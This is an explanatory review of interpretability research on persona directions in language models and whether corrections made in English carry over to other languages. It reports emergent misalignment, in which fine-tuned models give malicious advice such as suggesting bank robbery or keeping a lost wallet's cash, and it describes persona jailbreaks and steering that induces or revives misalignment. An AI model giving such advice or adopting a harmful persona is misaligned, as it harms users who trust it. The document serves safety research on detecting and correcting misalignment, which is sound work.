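# Do misaligned persona directions transfer across languages and cultural registers?

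## Persona directions, and what it means for one to transfer

A persona direction is a pattern in a large language model's internal numbers that is associated with a kind of character, such as a helpful assistant or a malicious one. In 2025, researchers began publishing methods for finding and adjusting these patterns, hoping to detect early when a model is becoming harmful and correct it. Nearly all work so far has used English prompts and answers.

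Suppose a developer finds the direction for a harmful character in English, corrects the model along it, confirms that the harmful answers to English questions have stopped, and then releases the model to speakers of a hundred languages. The correction may not protect someone who writes in Swahili, or in a register (a way of speaking suited to a setting or group) far from that of the test questions. Whether it does depends on how the model represents character in that language or register and on what the correction does to the model's computation.

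### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and most persona research uses activations from this stream. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, each such activation has 5,120 numbers.

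Those numbers mark a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Persona research rests on the finding that some directions correspond to traits. For example, the further an activation lies along the direction for sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), the more sycophantic the model's text tends to be.

The usual way to find such an arrow is the difference of means. Researchers collect answers that show a trait and answers that do not, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

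v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Whatever the two groups share, such as topic or language, cancels in the subtraction. After v is rescaled to length 1, the projection of any activation h on v is the dot product h·v, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. It measures how far h extends along v.

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two directions u and w point the same way:

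cos(u, w) = (u·w) / (|u| |w|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. In 5,120 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude, so even 0.2 would be unlikely by chance. Chance is not always the right baseline, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared several fine-tuned versions of that Qwen model and found a similarity of 0.11 even where the added weights were random, about eight times the chance level.

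### Steering, removal and capping

Once researchers have a direction, they can change activations along it while the model writes. In the formulas below v has length 1. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h → h + αv

A positive α pushes towards the trait and a negative α pushes away from it. The right size for α depends on the size of the activations, which varies a good deal. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used a coefficient of 2,000 for Google's Gemma 2 27B and 200 for Qwen 3 32B for the same purpose. To make strengths comparable, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the push by the average length of the activations at that layer, so that the coefficient is a fraction of that average.

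Removal, also known as ablation, takes away whatever an activation has along the direction:

h → h − (h·v)v

The projection on v is then exactly zero, and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was. Capping is gentler. It sets a floor τ and acts only on activations that fall below it:

h → h + max(0, τ − h·v)v

If the floor is 5, capping raises a projection of 3 to 5 and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. Capping therefore leaves ordinary answers mostly unchanged, as long as their activations project above the floor.

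### How researchers extract a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the difference-of-means method, starting from a plain description of a trait. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the steps. A strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other for its absence. The same model also writes a grading rubric and forty questions, half for extraction and half for later testing. The target model answers each question ten times under each prompt. A language model, called an LLM judge, scores these answers, and the researchers keep only those whose scores match the prompt that produced them. They then average the activations over the tokens of each answer and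 subtract one group's mean from the other's.

One question for the trait "evil" is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Moskvoretskii and colleagues illustrate the trait with the advice to keep the money and return the empty wallet.

Chen and colleagues could raise or lower traits by steering with these vectors. They also found that a model's movement along a vector during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) predicted how its behaviour would shift. Nadaf points to limits that Chen and colleagues state themselves. Much of the success in monitoring came from distinguishing types of prompt, and the correlations shrank once they controlled for prompt type. Steering at a single layer did not always stop a model from picking up a trait in training. Bad traits also tended to move together, so a rise along the "evil" vector may not be specific to that trait.

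The procedure requires a model that understands the prompts and writes fluent answers, and a judge that can grade them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied it to partly trained versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its training checkpoints. They could extract vectors only once the model could write coherent text, and they warn that the direction may exist before the method can find it. The same caution seems right for a language that a model writes badly.

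Refusals can also block extraction. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two open models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any "evil" examples, which left one side of the subtraction empty. A vector extracted from a fine-tuned variant still worked in the original model, so a failed extraction does not show that a model lacks the direction.

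In OLMo-3-7B, the vectors became extractable within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Vectors from those early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues saw broadly the same pattern in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. If character directions come from pretraining text, the amount of text in each language might affect how well a model forms them. Researchers call that amount the language's resource level. A convenient measure is the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A share above 1% is high, 0.1 to 1% is medium, and below 0.1% is low.

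### Emergent misalignment and the "toxic persona"

Interest in harmful personas grew out of an unexpected fine-tuning result. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data is called emergent misalignment. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues saw it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

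Other narrow data has the same effect. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggests robbing a bank to a user who needs money quickly.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal change behind this. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction and only a few active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they steered with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

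The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text and fiction. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that ask the model to take on a persona. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions reduced them. OpenAI notes that subtracting it suppressed misaligned answers almost completely in the model trained on insecure code, but less so in the one trained on bad legal advice.

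The feature also worked as a detector, since its rise in activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in the behavioural test. This could help developers, who cannot test a model's answers in every situation or language. But Wang and colleagues call their case relatively easy, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and an automatic grader could spot it.

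They propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes a bad character more likely, since such a character would give that advice, and the model also picks up the character's other behavior. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, so a misaligned model seems to draw on more than one character.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main result in four open models. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Steering the other way cut misalignment to about 1% in the best cases. However, the features that induced misalignment most strongly did not reliably suppress it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, they failed to do so across the different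 kinds of harmful training.

### One direction in several fine-tunes

If fine-tuning on bad medical advice and fine-tuning on bad financial advice activate the same persona, they should change a model in the same direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that they largely do. In Nadaf's account of their experiments, the difference-of-means directions for models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 at all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at a single layer cut them to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models fine-tuned on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

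This is the strongest evidence that a misaligned persona direction can transfer at all, but it is easy to overinterpret. All those models began as copies of one released model, and their weights differed while the test questions stayed in English. Transfer across languages instead involves a single set of weights processing different text.

Later work further supports a shared mechanism. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) traced the direction in three fine-tunes of a small Qwen model back to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Three of the five most important heads were the same in every fine-tune. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% after financial training, and from 38.9% to 22.9% after medical training. The test had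 only nine prompts, but replacing random sets of heads was much less effective.

Nadaf extracted a small group of persona directions from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing them only after harmful training eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Removing them throughout training also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have removed the model's ability to portray a reckless character at all.

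*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an honesty direction taken from the aligned version of Llama 3.3 70B reduced misalignment in a harmful fine-tune. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the steering method.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, reduced misalignment in one Qwen model from 21% to 10% by removing the persona direction. But steering another model away from the direction during training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, which should worry developers. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the steering. Whether the persona appeared also depended on the fine-tuning method. On identical insecure code, training only a small set of added weights gave 3.4% misaligned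 answers, while full fine-tuning gave 0.3%.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that part of the phenomenon may come from surface features of the training data, such as the length of answers. It finds no stable internal signature that predicts when misalignment begins. However, its evidence comes from the path the weights take during training, rather than from the directions that Soligo and Nadaf removed with clear effects on behaviour. It seems reasonable to accept that the direction is real in the Qwen models used in most of these tests, but how general it is remains less certain.

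### The Assistant Axis

A developer can also start from the character the model is supposed to have. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five system prompts and the same 240 questions, for 1,200 answers per role. The models also answered these questions as the default assistant. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean across all the roles the model fully played. A high projection onto this axis means the model is acting as its usual assistant.

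Lu and colleagues also ran principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data, on the roles alone. The direction of greatest variation was close to the Assistant Axis, with a similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so the axis was not an artefact of that subtraction.

They then used the axis for capping, with the floor set at the 25th percentile of projections from a pool of 912,000 answers, roughly where the average assistant answer lies. They capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen 3 32B and sixteen in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

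The Assistant Axis measures how far a persona is from the assistant, not how harmful it is. Lu and colleagues found that the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon role led to many harmful answers. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), the misaligned persona direction is nearly perpendicular to the axis, with cosines of 0.10 in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. Nadaf measured a larger overlap, 0.565, between the assistant direction and the persona directions from the Qwen experiments, but removing the persona directions prevented misalignment equally well with or without that overlap. Showing that the Assistant Axis transfers to another language would therefore provide little evidence about whether the misaligned direction does.

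The axis may not be unique. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only as a measuring scale, without treating it as the one true assistant direction. Readings on the axis also depend on the setting. In Lu and colleagues' conversations of up to 15 turns, talk about coding kept models close to the assistant. But *ContextEcho* (2026), which compares 23 models from ten organisations, found substantial drift in some of them over much longer coding sessions.

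### Four senses of transfer

To say that a persona direction "transfers" to another language can mean at least four things, and they can come apart.

The simplest claim of transfer is that the direction is the same in both languages. To test this, researchers can extract a vector separately in each language and compute the cosine between the two. Because each vector comes from a subtraction within one language, anything that marks all text in that language cancels out, so a high cosine suggests that the model represents the trait similarly in both.

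Two languages can share a direction but differ in scale or threshold. The trait may shift activations less along the direction in one language than in another, as researchers found for the refusal direction (the one that separates harmful from harmless requests), whose signal is present but weaker across 23 languages. Or all activations in a language may sit higher or lower along the direction. That offset cancels in a difference of means, but not when a cap compares a raw projection with a fixed floor.

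In an invented example, ordinary assistant answers in English project at 20 and role-played ones at 10, so the developer sets the floor at 15. In another language they project at 12 and 2. The direction and the gap of 10 are the same in both languages, but the cap raises the projection of every ordinary answer in the second language by 3. If the figures there were 28 and 18, the cap would never act, even on a model that had fully left the Assistant persona. Researchers have since measured the Assistant persona in 31 languages, which makes it possible to look for such offsets.

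A third claim is that steering with the direction changes the model's behaviour in the same way in both languages. This can be tested by steering with the English vector while the model answers in the other language, then grading the answers. Detection and control need separate tests, and so do positive and negative α, because Vetter and colleagues found features that could cause misalignment but not remove it. Kelkar and colleagues also found that the sign needed can differ between models. Steering towards a "scientist" role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen they had to steer away from that role to reduce it.

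Finally, users need a correction made in one language to hold in another. A correction is any intervention meant to reduce misaligned behaviour, whether or not it involves a direction. Wang and colleagues repaired their insecure-code model almost completely with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned answers, but they suspect that repair with data from a different field mainly suppresses the misbehaviour and does less to undo the original training. A suppressed trait can return, as Nadaf found after editing the direction out of a model's weights. Steering at the same strength as before brought the misalignment back, and a suitable prompt could also revive the tendency. Switching to another language might have the same effect, but Nadaf did not test this.

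### What a cosine of 0.4 implies

Suppose that u is the direction for a harmful trait in English and w the direction for the same trait in another language, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.4. The angle between them is about 66 degrees. Now the developer steers with a push of 10 along u. Its effect along w is

10 × 0.4 = 4

and the rest of the push goes sideways, perpendicular to w:

√(10² − 4²) = √84 ≈ 9.2

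So the push moves the model 4 units along w, the direction that matters in the other language, and 9.2 units perpendicular to it. Removing u has an even smaller effect. If an activation lies 10 units along w, its projection on u is 4, and subtracting 4u lowers its projection on w by only 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, to 8.4. In general, steering achieves a fraction of the intended movement equal to the cosine, here 40%, and removal achieves a fraction equal to the cosine squared, here 16%.

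The developer could push harder. A push of 25 along u would give the full 10 along w, but it would also add about 23 units at right angles to w, and too much steering can make a model's answers incoherent. In Nadaf's injection experiment, 98% of answers were still coherent at a dose of 0.30, but fewer than 5% were at 0.50.

This arithmetic does not determine how behaviour changes, because that also depends on what the sideways movement does, and part of that movement may do nothing. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why with a linear approximation. For a small push, the change in output is roughly αJv, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to changes at that layer. If J turns some nonzero vector into zero, adding that vector to v has no visible effect. Infinitely many directions then have the same effect on the output,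 and u and w could be two of them despite their low cosine.

A vector's component perpendicular to the target direction may also help it steer the model. Kelkar and colleagues compared a vector built to control sycophancy with ready-made vectors for roles such as "skeptic" and "judge". The absolute cosines between them were below 0.17, yet three of the role vectors achieved on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The earliest vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted from OLMo had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones but could still steer the finished model. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that plain cosines can miss persona information that projecting the activations onto a few relevant dimensions reveals.

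The developer therefore needs to run the behavioural test in the other language whether the cosine is low or high. The test also needs random vectors of the same size as a control, because otherwise a fall in harmful answers may only mean that the model is easy to disturb. In Kelkar and colleagues' Qwen experiments, such random vectors also reduced sycophancy on average, though by widely varying amounts.

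## How much a model shares between languages

An English persona vector won't necessarily steer a model as intended while it writes Thai. It could work if, at some layer, the model has similar activations for English and Thai sentences with the same meaning. If the model instead keeps each language in a separate part of the activation space, the English vector may have no particular meaning in the Thai part.

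### Early, middle and late layers

Most researchers describe a multilingual model as working in three stages. Early layers combine tokens into words of the input language, middle layers handle meaning in a form largely shared across languages, and late layers produce words in the output language.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each internal feature from 0 (active in only one language) to 1 (equally active in all five). In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output, whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text. Four-layer models lacked this pattern, so it seems to require some depth. Arabic words often reached the model in small fragments,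 which it reassembled in layers up to the third. The layer where meaning becomes available may therefore differ between languages.

Models also seem to share grammar between languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tests three grammatical phenomena, including subject-verb agreement, in fifteen languages and four models. The models reuse the same mechanisms across languages, and do so more when the languages have similar structures.

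Translation quality can also test how much a model shares between languages. A model with a separate mechanism for each pair of languages should translate some pairs much better or worse than its ability in the two languages would predict. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, predicted translation quality between 18 languages from scores on a knowledge test in each language. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two separate scores explained 73.9% of the variation, and adding a term for their combination raised this only to 74.1%. The language the model translated into mattered much more than the language it translated from. Brinton and colleagues suggest that models may understand a language more easily than they write it fluently, although the gap could also come from the quality score they used. A model might likewise represent a trait well in a language but express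 it badly.

### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

These patterns do not prove that a model uses shared representations to produce its answers. Researchers can test that with activation patching, in which they copy an activation from one run of the model into another run and see how the output changes.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt gave five examples of a word and its translation, followed by a new word to translate. In a typical pair, one prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The researchers took the activation at the last token of the book prompt, after a single layer, and put it in the same place in the lemon prompt. Then they let the model finish. The result depended on the layer:

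| Layer of the copied activation | Word the model then favours |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The copy makes no difference up to layer 11. Between layers 12 and 16 it carries the output language, Italian, but not yet the concept, so the model wrongly translates the original word into Italian. After layer 16 it carries both the language and the concept.

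The concept could still be tied to the language it came from, with one representation for the German "book" and another for the Russian one. To find out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for the same word over prompts in several languages. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language. The average over k languages is then

z(concept) + (1/k) × [z(language 1) + … + z(language k)]

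and the concept survives intact. If the two were inseparable, the average would be a muddle that the model could not use. The researchers averaged over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs and inserted the result where the model was reading "lemon". The model produced "book" in Chinese, with a higher probability than when the activations came from a single language. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B, showed the same improvement.

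This is probably the best reason to expect a persona vector to transfer. If a trait adds the same component to activations in every language, Thai and English answers should yield the same vector. But Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts and note that they left out culturally specific ones such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Sycophancy may be closer to those than to a simple concept like "book", because what counts as flattery depends on local manners.

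How much a model shares between languages also depends on the layer. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took prompts that Gemma 3 4B handled badly and patched in activations from versions in other languages that it handled well. At layers 15 and 16, an activation from a prompt to translate into English switched the output to English, even when it came from an unrelated sentence. Content began to transfer at layer 17. On reading-comprehension questions, patching in the activation from the same question in another language gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. The model settled on a specific language other than English only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Qwen and a Llama model, at different depths. Researchers who compare persona vectors across languages at one fixed layer could therefore miss an overlap that appears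 slightly later.

### One circuit in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced part of the model with a substitute network of 30 million features and traced which features led to the answer. Some represented smallness, some represented the idea of an opposite, and some tracked the language of the text. The groups they identified as multilingual contained 27 features, 20 of which were active in all three prompts.

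They then changed each part separately in the original model. When they suppressed the "opposite" features and put in "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, again from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer.

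The synonym swap took effect at about four times the features' normal strength, and this threshold was similar in all three languages. This suggests that a steering coefficient tuned in English might be reusable in other languages, but the evidence comes from one operation on one adjective. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are the successes.

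A broader check used paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. The overlap for each pair of languages was the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

### English as the default

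A representation shared between languages can still be closer to one of them than to the others. Wendler and colleagues (2024) examined the middle layers of Llama 2 with the logit lens, which uses the model's final step to turn an earlier layer's activations into word probabilities. According to a summary by Harrasse and colleagues, English words appeared in those middle layers before words in the target language. One interpretation is that the model translates into English, works out the answer and translates it back.

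The training data seems to explain much of this. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) notes that English made up 89% of Llama 2's training data and cites Japanese-focused models that default to their main training language. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, without English, and its middle layers were shared in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues found multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that had stronger direct connections to English words, while other languages relied more on extra features to produce the word. A persona vector could share this imbalance and have a weaker effect outside English, even where its direction is right.

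Training on other languages also changes how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English and a second language with models trained only on English. In 32 comparisons, the second language shifted the representations of English concepts such as "wedding dress" by more than English-only training runs differed from one another, even after the researchers aligned the models' representations. So a direction extracted from English text in a multilingual model may already reflect the model's other training languages.

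### Models trained on one language each

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, August 2026) reports that models trained on different languages develop similar representations even without shared weights. Having one set of weights for all its languages may therefore not be the only reason a multilingual model shares representations between them. The researchers used small models, each trained on a single language, and compared them using centred kernel alignment, a measure that is high when sentences that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. Across 36 pairs drawn from nine languages, the average was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for randomly paired sentences.

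Similarity rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language. Better models were also more similar, and so were models of closely related languages. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. Difference in syntax was the best single predictor of similarity, with a correlation of −0.64. English paired with Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek or Amharic also scored well above the random pairing. But these models had comparable amounts of training data, whereas a commercial model may have seen thousands of times more English than Amharic.

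Centred kernel alignment ignores rotation, so it can treat two models as identical when they arrange sentences the same way, even if "evil" points in very different directions in each. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a few thousand translated sentences to find the rotation that best mapped one model onto another. With this rotation, they matched sentences to their translations 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it.

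They then took the English model's activation for a country, rotated it and patched it into the German model as that model completed a sentence about another country's capital. This raised the probability of the first country's capital in 85% of cases. Patching in the German model's own activation did so in 98% of cases, and patching in random activations did so in about half. Without the rotation, the English activation did worse than chance. Raising a probability is easier than changing the answer, so the 85% figure somewhat overstates how well the method works.

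The study makes it likely that a trait such as evil has a counterpart in any language with enough text, because the languages themselves seem to lead models to a similar arrangement. But it does not show that the English vector will work unchanged in another language. Dumas and colleagues needed no rotation because they worked within one multilingual model, which uses the same weights for all languages. How closely those shared weights align trait directions is a separate question.

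### Evidence that languages stay apart

In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) applied the logit lens to six Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models as they answered multiple-choice questions. At each layer they compared the probability of the answers in the language of the question with that of the same answers in English. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English answers were more probable. The larger models moved towards the language of the question, and in Gemma 2 27B the answers in that language were more probable from layer 22 onwards. A shift away from English was generally associated with lower accuracy and less agreement between languages, though less strongly in larger models. Adding a steering vector towards English improved the smaller models' answers.

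Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing in the larger of their two models, which seems to contradict this result, but the two groups measured different things. The logit lens shows which words an activation is closest to, while feature overlap counts the features two languages have in common. A large model could share most of its features between languages and still begin choosing Thai words earlier. The model families also differ, so it is unclear whether scale makes transfer easier. Results from a small open model may not hold for a large one.

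The sharpest separation between languages comes from experiments on editing facts. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 false facts based on Chinese culture, then added English versions. They edited models' weights to insert the facts in either Chinese or English, and tested the models in both languages. When they inserted 1,000 facts into Llama 3 8B with the MEMIT method, the Chinese edits scored 63% in Chinese and 20% in English. The English edits scored 75% in English and 44% in Chinese.

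The 44% probably reflects almost no transfer, though it looks like partial transfer. With another editing method, PMET, the same model scored 42–43% in Chinese and about 20% in English whichever language the researchers edited in. A model that had learned nothing from the edits would probably get roughly the same scores. If so, transfer was near zero in both directions.

The weight changes for the two languages were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.027 to 0.042. It is tempting to conclude that Chinese and English knowledge occupy separate spaces, as Hu and colleagues do. But a single edit of this kind has roughly the form

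Δ = r kᵀ

where k is the activation pattern that triggers the fact and r is the output the edit adds. The cosine between two such edits is the product of two other cosines:

cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) = cos(r₁, r₂) × cos(k₁, k₂)

If the Chinese and English names of a person produce very different triggers, the edits will be nearly perpendicular even if they add the same output. Steering has no trigger, because it adds the direction to every activation it reaches, so these results are little evidence about whether a persona vector will transfer. They are more worrying for corrections that change the weights, such as fine-tuning on English examples of good behaviour, because the model may learn to apply the correction only to English text. Hu and colleagues measured the cosines for facts rather than behaviour, in one layer of one model.

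Making representations more similar does not reliably improve transfer between languages either. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), Veitsman, Liu and Schütze trained XLM-R, a small model that encodes text but does not generate it, to represent translated sentences more similarly. They then trained it to classify English sentences and tested it in nine languages. The earlier alignment raised accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points when they trained only the final classification layer, but the gain disappeared when they trained the whole model. Measures of similarity did not reliably predict which models would do better. XLM-R is very different from a modern assistant, but the result supports testing behaviour even when two persona vectors have a high cosine similarity.

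### What this implies for character traits

A persona vector probably has a shared part and a part specific to the language. Write the English vector as s + e and the Thai one as s + t, where s is shared and e and t are perpendicular to s and to each other. If both vectors have length 1, their cosine is

(s + e)·(s + t) = |s|²

A cosine of 0.4 would then mean that the shared part makes up 40% of each vector's squared length. The cosine would not show whether the harmful behaviour depends on the shared part or on the rest.

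Nouns, antonyms, capitals and exam answers are also simpler than character, which builds up over a whole answer and shows partly in tone and word choice. Tone and word choice depend more on the late layers, where languages diverge. It seems reasonable to expect trait directions to overlap clearly between languages that a model knows well, and less in distant languages or those with little training text. Measuring that overlap, and how much of the behaviour transfers with it, requires extracting and testing the trait vectors themselves.

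## The Assistant persona measured in 31 languages

Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis, the direction from role-played characters towards a model's default assistant, entirely from English prompts. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (November 2026) extracted a separate axis in each of 31 languages and compared them. The Assistant Axis is not a direction for harmful character, but it has been measured in unusually many languages, and its associated correction, capping, relies on a fixed threshold. The same data can therefore show whether the direction, its strength and its threshold carry over together across languages.

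### One axis per language

Yoo and colleagues used Qwen 3 32B, an open model that supports more than 100 languages. Besides English, they chose 11 high-resource, 10 medium-resource and 9 low-resource languages, based on each language's share of Common Crawl pages in November 2024, a few months before the model's release.

They drew 30 of the original 275 roles at random, including alien, hacker, parent and shaman. They also drew 50 of the 240 questions, such as how to keep up friendships and whether a struggling student should leave college. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol translated each prompt into all 30 languages in a single call, to limit differences between the translations.

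Qwen then answered the questions in each role, and again with no role. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded how fully Qwen played the role in each answer from 0 to 3, and only answers graded 3 counted. Yoo and colleagues then computed each language's axis with the same subtraction used in the original English work. The main comparison uses layer 32, the middle of the model's 64 layers.

The smaller sample of roles and questions reduced accuracy only slightly. In English, the axis from 30 roles and 50 questions had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis from the full set, about the same as the 0.969 between two independent runs with the smaller sample.

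### How closely the directions agree

The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. It rose with a language's share of web text, with a correlation of 0.774. As a check, Yoo and colleagues also built a vector for the assistant character with the persona-vector method, using five roles from the far end of the axis as the contrast. The averages for each resource level were:

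| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the English Assistant Axis | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.577 |
| Cosine with the English vector, persona-vector method | 0.918 | 0.860 | 0.713 |
| Length of the vector, persona-vector method | 17.5 | 13.1 | 8.9 |
| Answers that fully played the role | 82% | 68% | 38% |

Both methods give the same order, but the second gives noticeably higher cosines, so an exact figure such as 0.577 partly reflects how the researchers built the axis. Within English, the vector from the second method had a cosine of 0.831 with the published Assistant Axis. For a typical high-resource language, switching language therefore changes the axis's direction about as much as switching method does in English. The change is much larger for low-resource languages.

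Noise could explain some of the difference, because random error makes two measured directions look less alike than they are. Two runs in Swahili had a cosine of 0.886, lower than the 0.969 for English. If r is the cosine between two runs in one language and the errors are independent, a single run has a cosine of √r with the true direction. The cosine measured between two languages is then

measured = true × √(r₁ × r₂)

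and for Swahili and English the true value would be

0.378 / √(0.886 × 0.969) ≈ 0.41

Yoo and colleagues do not make this correction, which is calculated here from the published figures. It supports their conclusion that sampling noise does not explain the low Swahili figure, but it cannot remove an error common to both runs, such as a badly translated role.

English is also not at the centre of the group. Leaving out Chinese, the other 29 languages have an average cosine of about 0.75 with English but 0.785 with one another. That suggests an axis averaged over many languages might fit a new language better than the English one. From the 0.785 figure, the average of 28 of these axes should have a cosine with the remaining one of roughly

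0.785 / √(1/28 + (27/28) × 0.785) ≈ 0.88

Yoo and colleagues did not test a pooled axis. Part of the resemblance may also come from the prompts, since the same model translated all 30 other sets from the English originals.

The pooled figure can be compared with results for simpler concepts. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares directions for positive and negative sentiment in single languages with a pooled multilingual vector. In a Qwen 3 model, the cosine was 0.985 for Chinese and 0.937 for Javanese. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so cosines with a pooled vector are always higher than cosines with English alone. Even against the pooled figure of 0.88, sentiment seems to transfer better than the assistant persona, as one might expect of a simpler property.

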